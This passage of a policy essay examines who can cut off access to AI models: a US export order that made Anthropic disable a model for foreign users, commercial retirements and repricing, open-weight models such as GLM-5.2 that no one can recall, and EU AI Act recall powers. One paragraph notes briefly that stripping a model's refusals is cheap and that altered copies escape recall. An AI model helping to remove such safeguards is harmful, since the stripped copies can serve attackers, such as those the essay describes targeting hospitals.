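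The episode showed that Anthropic could withdraw access quickly. On the evening the order came, it disabled a model that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Nobody could have done this with GLM-5.2. But Anthropic's control was very imprecise, because until the government supplied a list of organisations, the company could not tell a German engineer from an American one or from a Russian officer. More identity checks would allow narrower suspensions, but would also make it easier for a government to cut off one country at a time.

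### A power with few written limits

American export law was written for goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreigner. When a customer in Toronto sends a question to a model in Virginia, only text crosses the border. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the law.

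The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. It had often sent such letters to stop chip shipments to particular buyers in China, but had never applied one to every foreigner. Kessler testified that these letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026), and that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit other models.

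The government may not need to use those tools often. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order. People outside that group had no access to lose and no decision to appeal, but the effect on them was much the same as if their access had been withdrawn.

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process would help American companies plan. It would help customers in other countries less, because they could read the rules but would have no vote on them.

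### Ordinary withdrawals

Most people who lose access to a hosted model lose it for commercial reasons, as when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Providers usually announce retirements months ahead, so customers can prepare, but they have to retest their products on a new model that may behave differently.

A provider can also withdraw a model from some customers by changing the price. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its regular subscriptions a week after restoring it, and to charge for each use instead. After complaints, it postponed the change until 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). It then decided to keep Fable in two of its more expensive plans, but subscribers to cheaper plans would still pay per use. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes the reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers who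 can leave for a rival evidently have some power over a provider, which they did not have over the Commerce Department.

Other people never get access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it began refusing companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by firms from countries it does not serve. This is a reasonable precaution against a hostile government, but it also shuts out students and small clinics in China. Anthropic attributed 24,000 fraudulent accounts to Chinese developers, so regional blocks seem to stop ordinary users more reliably than determined companies.

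### What a downloaded copy protects against

In a description quoted by SemiAnalysis, Z.AI promises "no regional limits" on GLM-5.2. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use the model anywhere even if Z.AI later breaks that promise. AISI counts this among the benefits of open models, since providers can't change or retire a copy already in use. A company that tested its product on GLM-5.2 in June 2026 can run exactly the same model in 2030.

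A company that runs its own copy of a model can also end up keeping the model's flaws. If researchers find that GLM-5.2 writes insecure code in certain situations, Z.AI may fix the next version but not the old one. The company would then have to repair its copy, hire someone to do it or switch models, which is the work it had hoped to avoid.

Running the copy is expensive because GLM-5.2's files take up 1.51 terabytes, but storing it is cheap. An organisation can keep the files on a disk and rent machines to run the model only if its usual provider cuts it off.

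That insurance fails if the company renting out the machines is subject to the same government. It also covers only people who downloaded a copy in time. Someone who uses GLM-5.2 through Z.AI's own service depends on a Chinese company and the Chinese government, much as a Claude customer depends on Anthropic and the US government.

### How governments, developers and hosts limit open weights

The June order kept foreigners from using American models, and one company could carry it out. The July 2026 proposal would have barred American companies from using Chinese models. A ban on downloaded models would need the cooperation of every business that holds a copy, because the files would keep working after the ban took effect. Law-abiding businesses would stop using them, but criminals would continue.

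A ban could still affect many people outside the United States. Sivesind cites a report that Microsoft was considering offering Chinese models on its cloud. If the law stopped American cloud companies from hosting such models, their customers in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to find another host or buy their own machines. The number of people affected would depend on whether the law covered hosting for foreigners as well as use by Americans.

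Developers can set their own limits through licences. GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. Moonshot AI attached a more restrictive licence to Kimi K3. A licence can't stop a downloaded copy from working, so it has little effect on anonymous users. It matters to a company with customers and money to lose, because the developer can sue, and cautious lawyers may advise the company against using the model. A small hosting company may therefore decline to offer the model, even though criminals can still download it.

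Hosting sites can withdraw access more immediately. However, when Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, people who had already downloaded it kept their files. If Hugging Face took down a whole family of models, for instance under government pressure, it would most hurt developers with slow connections who had put off downloading several hundred gigabytes.

### What a European recall could reach

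Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider may offer to reduce the risk in some other way. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

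The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are products built on models. Withdrawing a system stops further supply. Recalling it means getting it back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The provider of a hosted model can do both by closing the service to European customers.

The provider of an open-weight model can remove the files from its own pages, ask hosting sites to delete their copies and close its own service in Europe, but it can't disable copies people have already downloaded. National authorities can act against a European business whose product presents a risk, so a bank or hospital might have to stop using the model. Probably no one would ever contact a private user with a copy at home.

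Altered copies are even harder to recall. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes its new provider only if the modification is large, which usually means it took at least a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. If the original developer recalled the model, a version without refusals would therefore stay in circulation, and the Commission usually could not ask the person who made it to recall it, because that person would not count as a provider.

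The power is therefore most useful before publication, when the Commission can tell a developer what evidence it expects, and perhaps in the first hours afterwards. It also depends on the Commission having some leverage over the developer. A large company that sells in Europe has a reason to obey, but one that only gives its weights away may have little to lose there.

### Who remains exposed

| Arrangement | Who can end access | Who is most exposed |
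|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | The provider or its government | Defenders abroad, and organisations a government leaves off its list |
| General API access | The provider or its government | Customers who can't switch quickly, and people in countries the provider doesn't serve |
| Open weights on rented machines | The host or its government | Users who can't move to another host |
| Open weights on the user's own machines | Nobody remotely, though the user's government can forbid use | Users who can't repair the model, and anyone an attacker uses it against |

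Opponents of the June order had several ways to press their case. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter to the government, members of Congress demanded an explanation, and a customer went to an American court. Britain could telephone the White House, and French politicians could call for more support for Mistral, a French developer. A clinic in Malawi that relied on Fable would have had none of these options. If a close ally had no chance of an exemption, a small country with little trade to bargain with was unlikely to get one.

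Open weights give such a clinic more security, provided that it or someone nearby can run them. The June order did not affect JibuDocs, the Kenyan legal database built on a Chinese open model. But the clinic and the Kenyan company have no more influence over the Chinese government than over the American one, and either government could stop its country's developers from publishing their next model. The clinic and the company would still have their current models, but these would slowly fall behind newer ones.

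Customers can reduce the damage by keeping their data, instructions and access rules outside any one provider's system, as Diana Kelley of the security company Noma advises in Sivesind's article. They can then change models without rebuilding everything else. Switching is easiest for a firm with engineers and a second supplier, and hardest for one that bought a finished product and may not know which model is inside it.

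These models can also harm people who never use them. If criminals use a hosted model to attack a hospital, the provider can ban them once it finds out. But nobody can withdraw a model that the criminals have downloaded, and the hospital had no say in the decision to publish it.
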